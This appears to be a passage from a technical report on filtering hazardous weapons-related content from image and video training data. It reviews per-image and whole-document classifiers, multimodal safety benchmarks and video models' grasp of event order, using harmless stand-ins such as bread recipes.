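| 3 | 0.03% | 0.3% | 3% |
| 30 | 0.3% | 3% | 26% |
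| 200 | 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 1,000 | 10% | 63% | almost 100% |

A classifier that is wrong about only one harmless frame in a thousand would flag about 18% of harmless 200-frame videos. To flag only 1% of them, it could be wrong about only one harmless frame in 20,000. Zaheer and colleagues saw errors accumulate in the same way in an experiment on adding up handwritten digits. A 1% error rate per digit implies a 40% chance of at least one mistake in 50 digits, which closely matched what they observed.

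Most web pages fall at the top of the table. *OBELICS* has 353 million images in 141 million documents, or about 2.5 per document, so a 0.1% error rate per image would affect about 0.25% of typical pages. Accumulated errors are mainly a problem for video and long illustrated documents.

#### Frames that fail together

The 18% figure is too high for most real videos because neighbouring frames look alike. If a classifier mistakes a garden hose for something dangerous in one frame, it will probably make the same mistake in the next.

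Suppose a classifier checks 100 harmless videos of 200 frames each and wrongly flags 20 of the 20,000 frames. If the mistakes are scattered at random, they will affect about 18 videos. If they come in two runs of ten consecutive frames, they will affect at most two videos. The error rate per frame is 0.1% in both cases. Without knowing how the mistakes cluster, a developer can say only that the error rate per video is between 0.1% and 20%.

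Carbonneau and colleagues describe a worst case in which a classifier mislabels only 1% of the members of each negative set but gets every one of those sets wrong.

A real example comes from medicine, where several companies sell software that looks for polyps, small growths that can become cancerous, in live video of a patient's bowel. Troya, Sudarevic and colleagues (2023), in *Direct comparison of multiple computer-aided polyp detection systems*, ran five versions and settings of such software on 101 videos with about 1.5 million frames. The systems raised false alarms on between 0.63% and 3.80% of frames. Even the lowest rate is an average of about 93 frames with false alarms per video. *A comparative study benchmarking colon polyp with computer‐aided detection (CADe) software* found similar rates, from 1.2% to 5.6%.

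Clustering helped less than one might hope. The review *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* summarises an earlier analysis in which one of these systems raised about 101 separate false alarms per video, most lasting only one or two frames. A doctor can ignore a box that appears for a fraction of a second, but a data filter that deleted every video with a flagged frame would probably delete nearly every video.

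Requiring an alarm to last six frames removed about 86% of the false ones but left around 15 per video. Requiring more than three frames also made the system miss some real polyps, especially flat ones. A developer could apply a similar rule to training videos, with the same trade-off. The rule still wouldn't detect frames that are harmless individually but hazardous together, because it would treat a run of low scores the same as one low score.

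### When one picture gives the document away

However, although the five versions of the polyp software recognised a polyp in only 51% to 68% of the frames that showed it, on average, three of them found all 93 polyps in at least one frame, and the other two missed one each. A detector that often misses a polyp in single frames can still find nearly all polyps if each one appears in many frames.

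The same could be true of hazardous documents. Suppose nearly all of them contain a kind of picture that almost never appears elsewhere. The maximum rule needs to catch only one such picture per document. If a document has three and the classifier has an independent 60% chance of catching each, the filter will flag the document 94% of the time.

Some of the single images described earlier, such as a legible screenshot of a whole procedure, would be good telltales. But a telltale doesn't have to teach anything. A distinctive cover page might identify a manual just as reliably. Deleting only the cover would leave the instructions intact, so a telltale isn't necessarily a keystone. The developer should usually remove the whole document rather than just the telltale.

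Per-image scoring also takes little compute. A developer can score each picture once and reuse the result wherever the picture appears, and about 16% of the images in *OBELICS* are repeats. The *Cosmos* filter uses an existing model to turn each frame into a feature vector, so only a small classifier has to be trained. Even a developer who plans to judge whole documents might reasonably run a per-image filter first.

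How well combining per-image scores works depends on what share of hazardous documents contain a telltale picture. If 95% do and the classifier catches 95% of those, recall is about 90%. If only 40% do, the same classifier's recall is about 38%, and the developer can't raise it much without flagging ordinary pictures.

For weapons procedures, the share is an open empirical question, and a developer could measure it:

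1. Experts label a sample of complete documents as hazardous or harmless. The harmless ones should cover the same subjects and show similar equipment.
2. The per-image classifier scores every picture, and the developer sets the threshold so that the maximum rule flags 1% of the harmless documents.
3. The developer counts the hazardous documents whose highest-scoring picture exceeds that threshold.
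4. A model that reads whole documents judges the same sample, also with a 1% false-positive rate.

If the two methods catch about the same share, the simpler maximum rule is good enough. If the maximum rule catches 40% and the document-level model 85%, most of the difference is hazard that the classifier can't detect in any single picture. To find out whether a better classifier could close the gap, the developer could show experts the pictures one at a time, mixed with pictures from other documents, and ask which ones would justify removal on their own.

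With 200 hazardous documents, a result of 90% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points. How the documents are chosen matters more than how many there are. If the developer finds them with an image classifier, the sample will consist mostly of documents with telltale pictures, and the maximum rule will look much better than it is. Searching by text would avoid that bias, though it would miss hazardous documents with few words. The developer could rehearse the procedure with bookbinding tutorials and catalogues of bookbinding tools, and publish the results without revealing anything dangerous.

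## How well do models judge pictures together with other pictures and text?

A model that processes a whole document could in principle detect hazardous combinations that pooled per-image scores miss. Several experiments from 2026 tested how well models do this, using either sets of pictures or one picture with a short text. Most of the hazards tested were social harms such as hate, self-harm and fraud, so the results are only indirect evidence about weapons procedures.

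### Pictures that are harmless one at a time

In *Safe Alone, Unsafe Together*, Lv, Cui and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University built 1,434 sets of pictures that are harmless individually but suggest something harmful together. One set shows scattered pills, an empty medicine bottle and a man lying down. For most of the sets, they had a language model describe a harmful scene and split it into separate clues, then used image generators to draw one picture for each clue.

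The sets cover seven categories: gore, regulated goods, sexual content, violence, financial crime, self-harm, and hate and extremism. Lv and colleagues added the same number of safe sets and held back 574 sets, half of them safe, for testing. Some models received the pictures separately, while others received them joined into one large image because commercial moderation services accept only one image at a time.

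| Model | Pictures | Unsafe sets caught | Safe sets passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | Separate | 5.6% | 99.3% |
| OpenAI's moderation service | Joined | 16.4% | 96.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | Separate | 75.6% | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | Joined | 58.5% | 89.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Separate | 86.1% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Separate | 94.1% | 67.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Joined | 64.1% | 90.9% |
| MiShield-8B | Separate | 92.0% | 90.2% |
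| MiShield-8B | Joined | 70.0% | 96.9% |

The two dedicated safety tools, Meta's Llama Guard 4 and OpenAI's service, did worst. General-purpose models did far better, and so did MiShield-8B, a small model that the Tsinghua team trained for this task.

Claude Opus 4.6 caught the most unsafe sets but passed only about two thirds of the safe ones. The published figures imply that it flagged 47 of the 287 safe sets, a false-positive rate of about 16%, and gave no usable label for another 47. A developer would have to decide separately what to do with documents that the model fails to label.

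Joining the pictures into one image made GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and MiShield miss more unsafe sets. Claude's recall fell by 30 percentage points. Llama Guard 4 did slightly better with joined pictures but caught only 9.4% of the unsafe sets. The other models may have done worse because they process each picture in less detail when it is part of a larger image.

These scores may overstate how well the three big general-purpose models perform, because GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also helped to label the data. If all three agreed about a set, their answer became its label, and people decided the rest.

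Some of the labels are also debatable. One set labelled safe pairs a meat market with anatomical models, while one labelled unsafe pairs a butcher's counter with people in lab coats examining mannequins. MiShield flagged the first and passed the second, the reverse of the labels. Many people would probably struggle to explain why the labels differ.

#### A second test with picture stories

In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with 969 hateful picture stories. Each story has two to five ordinary-looking panels that convey a hateful message in sequence. The researchers also made 990 harmless stories with similar panels and the same image generators, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising generated pictures.

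Llama Guard 4 caught 1.4% of the hateful stories, and the best dedicated safety model caught 34.9%. The best general-purpose model caught 67.5% when the pictures were separate and 66.7% when they were joined, so joining pictures doesn't always reduce detection much. Recall rose to 80.2% when a model described the pictures before judging them.

### How MiShield learned to connect pictures

MiShield started as Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model with about 8 billion parameters. Before training, it caught 45.0% of the unsafe sets and passed 96.2% of the safe ones. Training doubled the share of unsafe sets it caught and lowered the share of safe sets it passed by 6 percentage points.

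Lv and colleagues used a stronger model as a teacher. For each of the 2,294 training sets, the teacher worked in stages:

1. It listed three to five entities in each picture, such as objects, people and actions.
2. It looked for relations between entities in different pictures.
3. It deduced what the whole set implied and whether that was safe.

The team then shortened the result to three sentences, one for each stage, and trained MiShield to write them, followed by a label. For three pictures from the bread page, the first sentence might mention flour, a basket and an oven. The second would connect the dough in the basket to the loaf in the oven, and the third would conclude that somebody is baking bread.

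The researchers tested what each part contributes by leaving it out of the training examples. Accuracy fell from 91.1% to 88.0% without the entities, to 90.1% without the relations and to 90.4% without the deduction. On a test of 574 sets, these drops equal 18, 6 and 4 sets, so only the first is large enough to take seriously.

Even the first is doubtful. According to the paper's text, these experiments used a 4-billion-parameter model, but the 91.1% belongs to the 8-billion-parameter one. Elsewhere the paper gives the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy with full training as 87.6%. If that is the right comparison, every version with a part missing did slightly better than the full one. The experiments therefore show that training on picture sets helps a lot, but not that the three-stage explanation is the reason.

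More encouragingly, MiShield reached 86.7% accuracy on kinds of harm that the team left out of its training, compared with 84.7% for GPT-5.4 and 63.5% for the untrained Qwen3-VL-8B. This suggests that MiShield learned something general about connecting pictures. A developer would need this sort of transfer because public examples of hazardous weapons procedures are scarce and nobody should make more of them just to train a filter.

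However, most of the unsafe pictures came from image generators. If the safe sets contain more real photographs, MiShield may have partly learned to recognise generated images. Testing it on kinds of harm left out of training wouldn't reveal this, since those unsafe pictures could have the same generated look.

### A picture with a sentence

In *VLSU*, Palaskar, Gatys and colleagues at Apple (2026) tested models on pictures with text. They paired 8,187 real photographs from the web with short questions or remarks written by a language model. People graded the photograph alone, the text alone and the two together.

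Each grade is safe, borderline or unsafe. Borderline content mentions a harmful topic in an educational or informative way, without encouraging harm. One borderline example pairs a picture of a product with the question "What does this product do to rats?" Apple's researchers think a model should answer such questions, with some caution.

The borderline class matters for filtering because most legitimate material about dangerous subjects would probably fall into it. A chemistry textbook or a history of a weapons programme is relevant to weapons but is not a guide to making them. A developer has to decide which side of the threshold such documents belong on, and a test with only two labels can hide that decision.

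Three grades for each part and three for the whole allow 27 combinations, of which 17 occurred in practice. This makes it possible to compare pairs that are unsafe throughout with pairs that are unsafe only in combination:

- When the picture, the text and the combination were all unsafe, models gave the right grade about 90% of the time.
- When the picture and the text were each safe but the combination was unsafe, accuracy fell to between 20% and 55%, depending on the model.

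The second range is imprecise. Judging from the number of comparisons between graders, only about 42 of the 8,187 pairs are of this type, so a score of 50% would have a margin of error of about 15 points. The gap from 90% is too large to be due to sampling error, but the ranking of the models within the range means little.

#### Where the errors came from

In 34% of the errors on combinations of a picture and text, the model had graded each correctly on its own. Palaskar and colleagues take this as evidence that models fail to combine information from the two.

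The other 66% of errors also involved a mistake on the photograph, the text or both. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the better models in the study, graded 72% of the photographs and 81% of the texts correctly. If its mistakes on the parts were independent of each other and of its mistakes on the combinations, it would have had both parts right in about 58% of its errors on combinations. The lower figure of 34% suggests that misjudging a part often contributes to misjudging the whole. A developer would need a model that is better at judging both the parts and the combinations.

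The models' grades for the combination were also closer to their grades for the text than for the photograph. A data filter with the same tendency might do well on a captioned tutorial and badly on one whose pictures contain most of the information.

#### What an F1 score of 74.6 means

Palaskar and colleagues also ran a two-way test that counted borderline cases as safe. The best models, GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, each had an F1 score of 74.6 out of 100, while people scored 91. The human score may be slightly too high, because the researchers compared each grader with a majority vote that included the grader's own answer.

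A model with an F1 score of 74.6% and equal precision and recall would miss about a quarter of the unsafe pairs, and about a quarter of the pairs it flagged would be acceptable.

GPT-4o's F1 score of 54.1 on *VLSU* is only slightly better than the score of a filter that flags every pair as unsafe. About 33% of the pairs are unsafe, so that filter would have a precision of 33%, a recall of 100% and an F1 score of 49.

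Tests without harmless examples can be even more misleading. GLM-4.1V, an open model, scored 51.9 on *VLSU* but 99.8 on MSTS, an older test of 400 pairs that are all unsafe in combination although each part is safe. It apparently did well on MSTS by flagging nearly everything, so that score doesn't show whether it understood the combinations.

### When one part looks suspicious

Models also make the opposite mistake of flagging a harmless combination because one part looks bad. Palaskar and colleagues found that models regularly misjudged safe and borderline pairs if either the picture or the text was unsafe on its own. For example, they treated educational questions about disturbing historical photographs much like harmful requests.

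A model can also infer a false connection between several pictures. MiShield flagged a harmless set that showed a wooden crate, some straw and a green object with a textured surface, because it misidentified the object as a landmine. GPT-5.4 misclassified pictures of collectible tickets, cash and handwritten notes as evidence of an illegal deal. Pages about laboratory work contain many harmless objects that can be misread in this way, so a filter for weapons procedures could easily make the same kind of mistake.

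Some newer tests use harmless material that is designed to cause false alarms:

- *Omni-UBench* (2026) combines harmless requests with wording similar to that of attempts to trick models. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 37% of them. The test also replaces harmful content with meaningless filler, and one small model still flagged 87% of the results.
- Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Multi2AV-Safety*, used 428 harmless pairs in which one part looks unsafe. The best safety model flagged 42.5% of them, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 flagged 78.3%.

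Nemotron does much better on ordinary material. Singh, Doshi and colleagues (2026) report in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* that it flagged about 3% of harmless exam questions, documents and diagrams, mainly forms, scanned pages and charts. So its false-positive rate can be 3% or 78%, depending on which harmless material it is tested on. A developer can't assume that a rate measured on ordinary web pages also applies to pages about chemistry or microbiology, which a weapons filter has to distinguish from hazardous documents.

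Instructions can shift the balance between the two kinds of mistake. When Palaskar and colleagues told Gemini 1.5 to be harmless, it refused 90.8% of unsafe requests and 62.4% of borderline ones. When they told it to be helpful, the figures fell to 53.9% and 10.4%. The model became more permissive with both kinds of request, much as it would if a threshold had been moved. A filter needs better judgment as well as a different instruction to distinguish textbooks from hazardous instructions more reliably.

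### Can a model pass without combining anything?

A high score on a test of combinations doesn't prove that a model combined the parts. In *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations*, Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) examined five public tests of pictures with text and found a shortcut in each. In one test, a simple classifier perfectly separated safe examples from unsafe ones using only coarse colour statistics from the pictures. The five tests don't include *VLSU* or the Tsinghua test, so it is unclear whether those have similar shortcuts.

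Zhang and colleagues then built a test that requires using both the picture and the text. For example, a photograph of fresh or spoiled food is paired with a request to describe the dish or to serve it, which gives a group of four combinations. Only serving the spoiled food is unsafe. A rule based on just the photograph or just the request can identify the unsafe combination in at most half of such groups. A simple classifier that used Qwen3-VL-8B's internal state after it had processed both did so in 95.8% of the groups.

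However, another simple classifier reached 93.0% even though the model had processed the photograph and the text separately. It was linear, so it effectively added a score for the photograph to a score for the text. Adding the scores is enough here because only the unsafe case has both a risky photograph and a risky request.

Adding separate judgments of a picture and its caption can't establish whether the two belong together, as the example with swapped captions showed. A test for procedural hazard should therefore include swapped pairs. For example, "ten grams" next to a photograph of salt and "500 grams" next to a photograph of flour give a usable bread recipe, but swapping the captions makes it unusable. A model that gives both versions the same score is detecting that quantities are present without taking into account which ingredient each one measures.

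Zhang and colleagues also tested classifiers on a different public benchmark from the one they were trained on. The classifiers' chance of ranking a random unsafe example above a random safe one fell to between 48% and 67%, where guessing gives 50%. This result is less hopeful than MiShield's on new kinds of harm, and perhaps a better guide to real use, because MiShield's new examples came from the same dataset as its training examples.

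### How close are these tests to weapons procedures?

The Tsinghua test and *VLSU* are evidence that models can miss a hazard that exists only in a combination, but they don't measure procedural hazard. The Tsinghua test counts a set of pictures as unsafe if it *suggests* a harmful scene, even if it teaches the viewer nothing. Instructions can look innocent while explaining a harmful procedure in detail. The Tsinghua sets also have no captions, so they can't be used to test whether a model connects a quantity to the right object.

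Neither test has a category for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *VLSU*'s category for weapons and dangerous objects has 417 pairs, only 99 of them unsafe, and the Tsinghua test puts weapons in the same category as illegal drugs.

*FVH-Bench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is the public test that comes closest to measuring procedural hazard. The researchers judge generated images by what they enable instead of what they depict. The images include diagrams, documents and fake records, and one of the ten subject areas is chemical and biological risk. The researchers tested detectors on 500 images that people had confirmed as harmful and 200 harmless ones of similar kinds, such as guides, notices and infographics.

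| Detector | Harmful images caught |
|---|---|
| LlavaGuard | 1.6% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 14.6% |
| Llama Guard 4, with the request that produced the image | 43.0% |
| Shieldstral | 44.0% |
| GPT-5.4, with a general safety policy | 62.6% |
| GPT-5.4, checking conditions separately | 90.8% |

The last method checks whether an image has relevant content, whether that content could do real harm, whether the presentation supports the harmful use, and whether something in the context makes the image harmless. It needs an average of 1.57 model calls per image, instead of one. None of the detectors in the table flagged any of the 200 harmless images.

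Breaking the judgment into steps doesn't always help this much. In *VLSU*, Palaskar and colleagues asked models to describe the picture, summarise the text and then assess the two together. Weaker models improved by about 9 points, but stronger ones hardly changed. Zhu and colleagues' questions may work better because they specify what makes an image harmful, while the steps in *VLSU* only have the model look carefully.

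*FVH-Bench* reports combined results for all ten subject areas, including fraud and medical misinformation, so recall on chemical and biological material alone could be higher or lower. It also uses single images that each contain the whole procedure. *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026) uses pictures of chemical structures, but to test how Amazon's model answers questions about chemicals, not how well a filter judges documents.

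No public test appears to cover weapons-related procedures spread across several pictures or pages. Developers may have private ones, since a realistic test set would itself be hazardous. There also seem to be no published scores for newer models on *VLSU* or the Tsinghua test. Newer models would probably do better than the ones in these studies. But a developer with a billion images to filter may not be able to afford the strongest model, so the results for small models like MiShield are at least as relevant as results for stronger ones.

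### From a balanced test to a corpus

Half of the sets in the Tsinghua test are unsafe, but hazardous procedures make up a tiny share of web pages. Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 10 hazardous ones, and MiShield performs as it did on the test with separate pictures. It would catch about 9 of the 10, but it would also flag 9.76% of the 999,990 harmless documents, or about 97,600.

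| Model | Hazardous documents caught, of 10 | Harmless documents flagged | Harmless documents flagged per hazardous one caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.6 | 7,000 | 12,500 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.6 | 62,700 | 8,300 |
| MiShield-8B | 9.2 | 97,600 | 10,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.4 | 163,800 | 17,400 |

The models performed very differently on the balanced test, but in this corpus each would flag roughly 10,000 harmless documents for every hazardous one it caught. MiShield's F1 score would fall from 0.91 to about 0.0002.

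Losing 97,600 documents, about 10% of the corpus, may be acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues' word list removed only slightly less without measurable harm to unrelated abilities. The harm depends on which documents the filter removes. Losing a random tenth of the web would matter little to most models, but a filter that is too sensitive to suspicious objects might remove a large share of the pages that teach laboratory work.

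A second check could reduce the number. If a second model with the same error rates reviewed everything MiShield flagged, and its mistakes were independent of MiShield's, about 9,500 harmless documents and 8.5 hazardous ones would remain flagged. In practice, the two models' mistakes would overlap, because a crate that looks like a weapons store to one may well look like one to the other. Combining two good classifiers can also give disappointing results, as it did in the two-step text filter that Chen and colleagues built.

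MiShield's false-positive rate would have to fall from about 10% to about 0.001% for even half of the documents it flags to be hazardous. None of these tests is large enough to measure such a low rate. A model that made no mistakes on the 287 safe sets in the Tsinghua test could still have a true false-positive rate as high as 1%. One that made no mistakes on the 200 harmless images in *FVH-Bench* could have a rate as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 false alarms per million harmless documents. To show that a rate is below 0.001%, a developer would need to test about 300,000 harmless documents without a false alarm.

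Developers already have that many harmless documents, because almost everything in a corpus is harmless. They could run the filter on a large random sample, count the flagged documents and have people check a few hundred of them. This would give a good estimate of the false-positive rate without needing any hazardous examples. Recall is harder to measure, since a random sample of a million documents might contain only 10 hazardous ones, and nobody would know which they were.

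## How well do models judge whole videos and the order of events?

In tests of image sets, the model receives the pictures together. But in a video, two connected events may be ten minutes apart, and the model may never receive the frames that show one of them.

### From a recording to a model's input

Most video models don't process every frame. Software picks a limited number, shrinks them and passes them to the model in order, with numbers marking each frame's position. Some systems also write each frame's time as text, or add the sound or a transcript. Information about the order of events can get lost at every stage.

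Suppose the software takes 30 frames from a ten-minute bread video, one every 20 seconds. If the baker spends two seconds adding salt, there is only about a 10% chance that any frame shows it. Later frames can still show the results of some steps, such as risen dough, but they won't show the salt because it dissolves.

Frames can also show that two things happened without showing which came first. *EvOrderBench* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a lamp and a notebook. In the early frames the lamp is off and the notebook is closed, and in the late ones the lamp is on and the notebook is open. Two frames from the middle would settle the order, but without them the right answer is that the order is unclear.

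Feng and colleagues built 579 sets of questions like this from real recordings. When the frames established the order, the best open models were nearly as accurate as three closed models from Google and OpenAI. When the frames didn't, the closed models correctly declined to give an order at least 90% of the time, while the best open model did so 83% of the time and most open models less than 70%. Two people who independently labelled a sample agreed on 125 of 128 inputs, so the correct answers were rarely subjective. A developer who uses an open model to list the steps in a video should therefore expect it to make up some of the order.

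The position numbers can cause errors too. In *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, Rahman (2026) played clips backwards to two families of small open models but left the position numbers running forwards. When asked which way something moved, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL gave an answer that matched the frames 65% of the time. Molmo2, at the same size, gave the opposite direction 67% of the time because it relied on the numbers. It did much better when the numbers matched the reversed frames. The two models get similar scores on an ordinary test, so a developer couldn't tell from those scores that a numbering bug could make one of them misjudge sequences.

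Models also tend to interpret events as running in their usual direction. Rahman found that accuracy fell by 19 to 33 percentage points on reversed clips, and that most models' wrong answers were mainly those that fit the forward version. For example, they described a reversed recording of a construction site as a building going up. In *Stress Tests REVEAL Fragile Temporal and Visual Grounding in Video-Language Models* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5-nano detected nothing odd in a reversed video of water being poured into a cup.

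When a video includes speech, a model must also match the words to the right moments. *MuLA-Bench* (2026), a test of long recordings, includes a Turkish one in which a stitch count rises from 63 to 69 at 16:06. Several models found the event but placed it at 14:32, 15:57 or 16:26. Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 59.6% of questions about the order of events, but only 22.9% of those about exact times. In a cooking video, a 20-second error could lead a model to match a quantity to the wrong ingredient.

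### Do models use the order they receive?

A filter that ignores frame order must give a clip and its shuffled version the same score. Even a model that receives the frames in order may not use that order, so the usual check is to shuffle the frames and measure how much accuracy falls.

On most public video benchmarks, models' accuracy hardly falls when the frames are shuffled. *Video-Index* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) audited 115 benchmarks and completed the shuffling check on 51 of them, where models kept a median of 96% of their accuracy. On 8 of 78 benchmarks, models given a single frame scored within five percentage points of their score on the full video. These results reveal more about the tests than about the models, because questions such as what colour a bowl is don't depend on the order of the frames.

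Rahman separated questions that need several frames from those that also need the frames in order. The table gives the average gains for Qwen3-VL, in percentage points.

| Question about | Gain from the full video over one frame | Gain from correct order over shuffled frames |
|---|---|---|
| How something changed | 52 | 37 |
| Which event came first | 21 | 30 |
| Direction of movement | 19 | 12 |
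| Speed | 11 | 1 |
| Which action it is | 5 | 1 |

A single frame is nearly enough to name an action, while judging speed requires several frames but not their order. In the second row, putting the frames in order helps more than adding frames does, because the single frame was the clip's first, which often shows what happened first.

Two tests measure models' use of order better than most. Vinoground pairs videos whose captions use the same words in a different order, and TimeBlind pairs nearly identical videos whose correct answers are opposite. According to *ORDO* (2026), models score at about chance level on both when the frames are shuffled, so a good score on either requires order. Training can also improve how models use order. *ORDO* reports that training on questions whose answers depend on order raised TimeBlind scores by about 11 to 15 points more than training on questions whose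 answers don't. *Seeing the Arrow of Time in Large Multimodal Models* (Xue, Luo and Grauman, 2025) had already reported gains from rewarding a model for interpreting a clip and its reverse differently.

*What Do Verifiable Rewards Teach Video-Language Models About Time?* (2026) reports no clear advantage for frames in the true order in 38 of 41 comparisons. On one set of questions, Qwen3-VL-8B got 37% right with ordered frames, 40% with shuffled frames and 17% with none, so it used the frames but apparently not their order. That set had only 105 questions and could easily have missed a modest advantage.

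*VIRA-Bench* (2026), which uses recordings of online tutoring, is probably the most relevant test for instruction. One type of question covers the sequence in which a tutor steps in, the student responds and the tutor follows up. Shuffling the frames but not the transcript cut a Gemini model's accuracy on these questions from 56.4% to 32.8%, so the model was clearly using the order of the frames even though it also had the transcript.

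Current models can use the order of events in a video, but how well they do so depends on the model and the question. A developer can't rely on a public leaderboard to choose a model. *IsoVRBench* (2026) tested nine models that score video quality and found no significant correlation between their ability to detect shuffled frames and their ranking on any of five published benchmarks.

#### How far behind people are they?

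Several tests from 2026 include human scores. None of them measures order alone, but they all require following or interpreting events in video.

- Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, asked about things a clip implies but doesn't show. On video questions GPT-6 Astra scored 51.1% and people 91.9%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.9%, so models are improving quickly.
- *Video-MME-Logical* (2026) tests reasoning about events over time. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model tested, scored 28.6% and people 95.9%.
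- *Not Another Text Benchmark* (2026) has a task on predicting what comes next, on which Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 69.6% and people 80%. On a task that requires telling similar frames in a sequence apart, they scored 30% and 44%, where guessing gives 25%.
- *VideoZeroBench* (2026) asks for small details in videos. On 50 questions that people also answered, Gemini 3 Pro scored 22.0% and people 67.6%.

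Models struggle partly because they have to find the right moment in a video. When *VideoZeroBench* supplied the relevant times and places, Gemini 3.7 Flash's score on the full test rose from 24.8% to 40.0%. A hazard filter would have the same trouble with a long recording where only one minute matters.

Guo and colleagues excluded questions that need special expertise, so a model might do relatively better on a technical procedure, where its knowledge of chemistry or biology helps. But the gap is large enough that a developer should not assume a model understands a demonstration as well as an ordinary viewer would.

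### Following a recipe

To judge whether a video teaches a harmful procedure, a model would need to:

- tell a demonstration from footage that merely shows equipment;
- recognise each step and the materials it uses;
- connect spoken or written quantities to the right step;
- notice whether essential steps are missing;
- know that the procedure is harmful.

Research on instructional video, mostly about cooking, covers the middle three fairly well. Researchers usually test them by asking a model to find mistakes, because a model can detect some mistakes only by comparing a step with the instructions. *Online Mistake Detection in Instruction-Conditioned Procedural Video* (2026) gives the example of someone using tape where the manual calls for glue, which would look fine to a viewer without the manual.

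*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of VLMs for Zero-shot Procedural Mistake Detection* (Ozsoy, Doorenbos and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.5, a large open model, on finding mistakes in videos of procedures, without training it for the task. The model received a numbered list of steps and a video at four frames per second. It divided the video into actions, matched each to a step, and reported wrong and missing steps with an explanation.

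On videos of five simple recipes, the model detected errors with 84.1% accuracy, compared with 79.7% for the best system trained on labelled videos. For omitted steps it scored 72.1%, slightly below the best trained system's 75.1%. On a stricter measure, which counts a detection only if it overlaps the labelled stretch of video by at least half, the model scored 41.0 out of 100 on these recipes and 17.9 on longer, more varied ones. Some of its apparent errors were debatable. For example, it accepted pouring water into a cup and then into a bowl, which was labelled a mistake. In other cases it misidentified objects, such as mistaking raisins for coffee or a knife for a spoon.

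Ozsoy and colleagues don't report a separate score for steps in the wrong order. A related test on sequences of pictures, *Order Matters* (2026), found that models have more trouble noticing that two adjacent pictures have been swapped near the beginning or middle of a sequence than near the end. Filters that judge short clips separately would do worse, because they have no record of earlier steps. The review *Vision-Based Mistake Analysis in Procedural Activities* (2025) warns that such methods can overlook steps that are missing or in the wrong order.

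Exact compliance with instructions doesn't always matter. *Post-Training VLMs for Video Mistake Detection* (2026) describes a recipe that calls for cooking mushrooms for three to five minutes until they are soft and brown. One model gave too much weight to the cooking time and too little to whether the mushrooms were done. A hazard filter could make a similar mistake by passing a video because one timing is wrong, even though a viewer could still learn the procedure from it.

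These results probably overstate how well the same models would do as filters, because the researchers gave them the recipe, whereas a filter has to work out what somebody is making from the video alone. A developer could give the filter detailed descriptions of harmful procedures to compare with, but that collection would itself be sensitive. There is also less evidence on laboratory work than on cooking. *SciVideoBench* (2025), which tested models on research-level questions about videos of experiments, reported consistently low accuracy, but those models are now more than a year old.

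Cost may be less of an obstacle. Ozsoy and colleagues processed 28 hours of video in 88 minutes on a machine with four H100 processors. At that speed, a million hours of video would take 100 such machines about three weeks, which a developer training on that much video could probably afford.

### SafeLens, a fast and slow moderator

Companies already use models to moderate video, but for different harms. A well-documented recent example is SafeLens, which Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026), in *SAFELENS*, designed to spend little time on easy videos and more on hard ones. It works as follows:

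1. The software samples between 2 and 20 frames, at most one per second, and shrinks them to 384 by 384 pixels.
2. A small model, Qwen3-VL-2B, processes the frames along with a written policy. A probe, which is a very small classifier, uses the model's internal state to estimate the probability of each of six kinds of harm and of the video being safe.
3. If the highest probability is at least 90%, SafeLens returns that answer.
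4. Otherwise, another model writes a caption for each frame separately. Qwen3-VL-2B then receives the frames, the captions and the probe's estimates, and writes out its reasoning before choosing a label.

The fast stage takes about 0.04 seconds and the slow one about 5 seconds. The average on the test clips was 1.76 seconds, which implies that about a third of them went to the slow stage.

#### What its categories leave out

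The six categories are sexual content, harassment, violence, deceptive information, illegal or regulated activities, and hateful or extreme content. The illegal activities category covers selling weapons, arson, explosions and war scenes. No category covers instruction in making a weapon. Under this policy, war footage in a documentary should be flagged, but a calm demonstration at a laboratory bench might not match any category.

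Adding a category to the policy would be easy, but the training data would also need examples of it. Nahin and colleagues trained SafeLens on about 48,000 clips. They selected these from the public part of SafeWatch, a collection of two million videos, after finding that many of its automatic labels were wrong. No comparable public collection of weapons instruction exists.

#### How accurate it is

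The main test used 535 AI-generated clips averaging six seconds each. The table shows the share of clips that each model categorized correctly.

| Model | Average over all seven labels | Illegal activities | Safe clips |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLens | 76.7% | 70.5% | 79.5% |
| SafeLens, fast stage only | 73.1% | 73.1% | 87.6% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 62.9% | 60.2% | 87.1% |
| SafeWatch-8B | 59.5% | 23.1% | 90.8% |
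| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 52.6% | 90.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.9% | 51.3% | 88.5% |
| OmniGuard-7B | 47.5% | 47.5% | 85.3% |

SafeLens has the highest average, but it labelled about 20% of the safe clips as harmful, roughly twice GPT-5.4's rate. The safe clips may be harder to classify than ordinary videos, so its false-positive rate on a corpus could be lower. The scores also penalise a model for choosing the wrong kind of harm, which matters little for filtering if the clip would be removed either way. Some of SafeLens's advantage probably comes from learning SafeWatch's labelling conventions, since training on SafeWatch data alone raised Qwen3-VL-2B's average from 38.4% to 65.6%.

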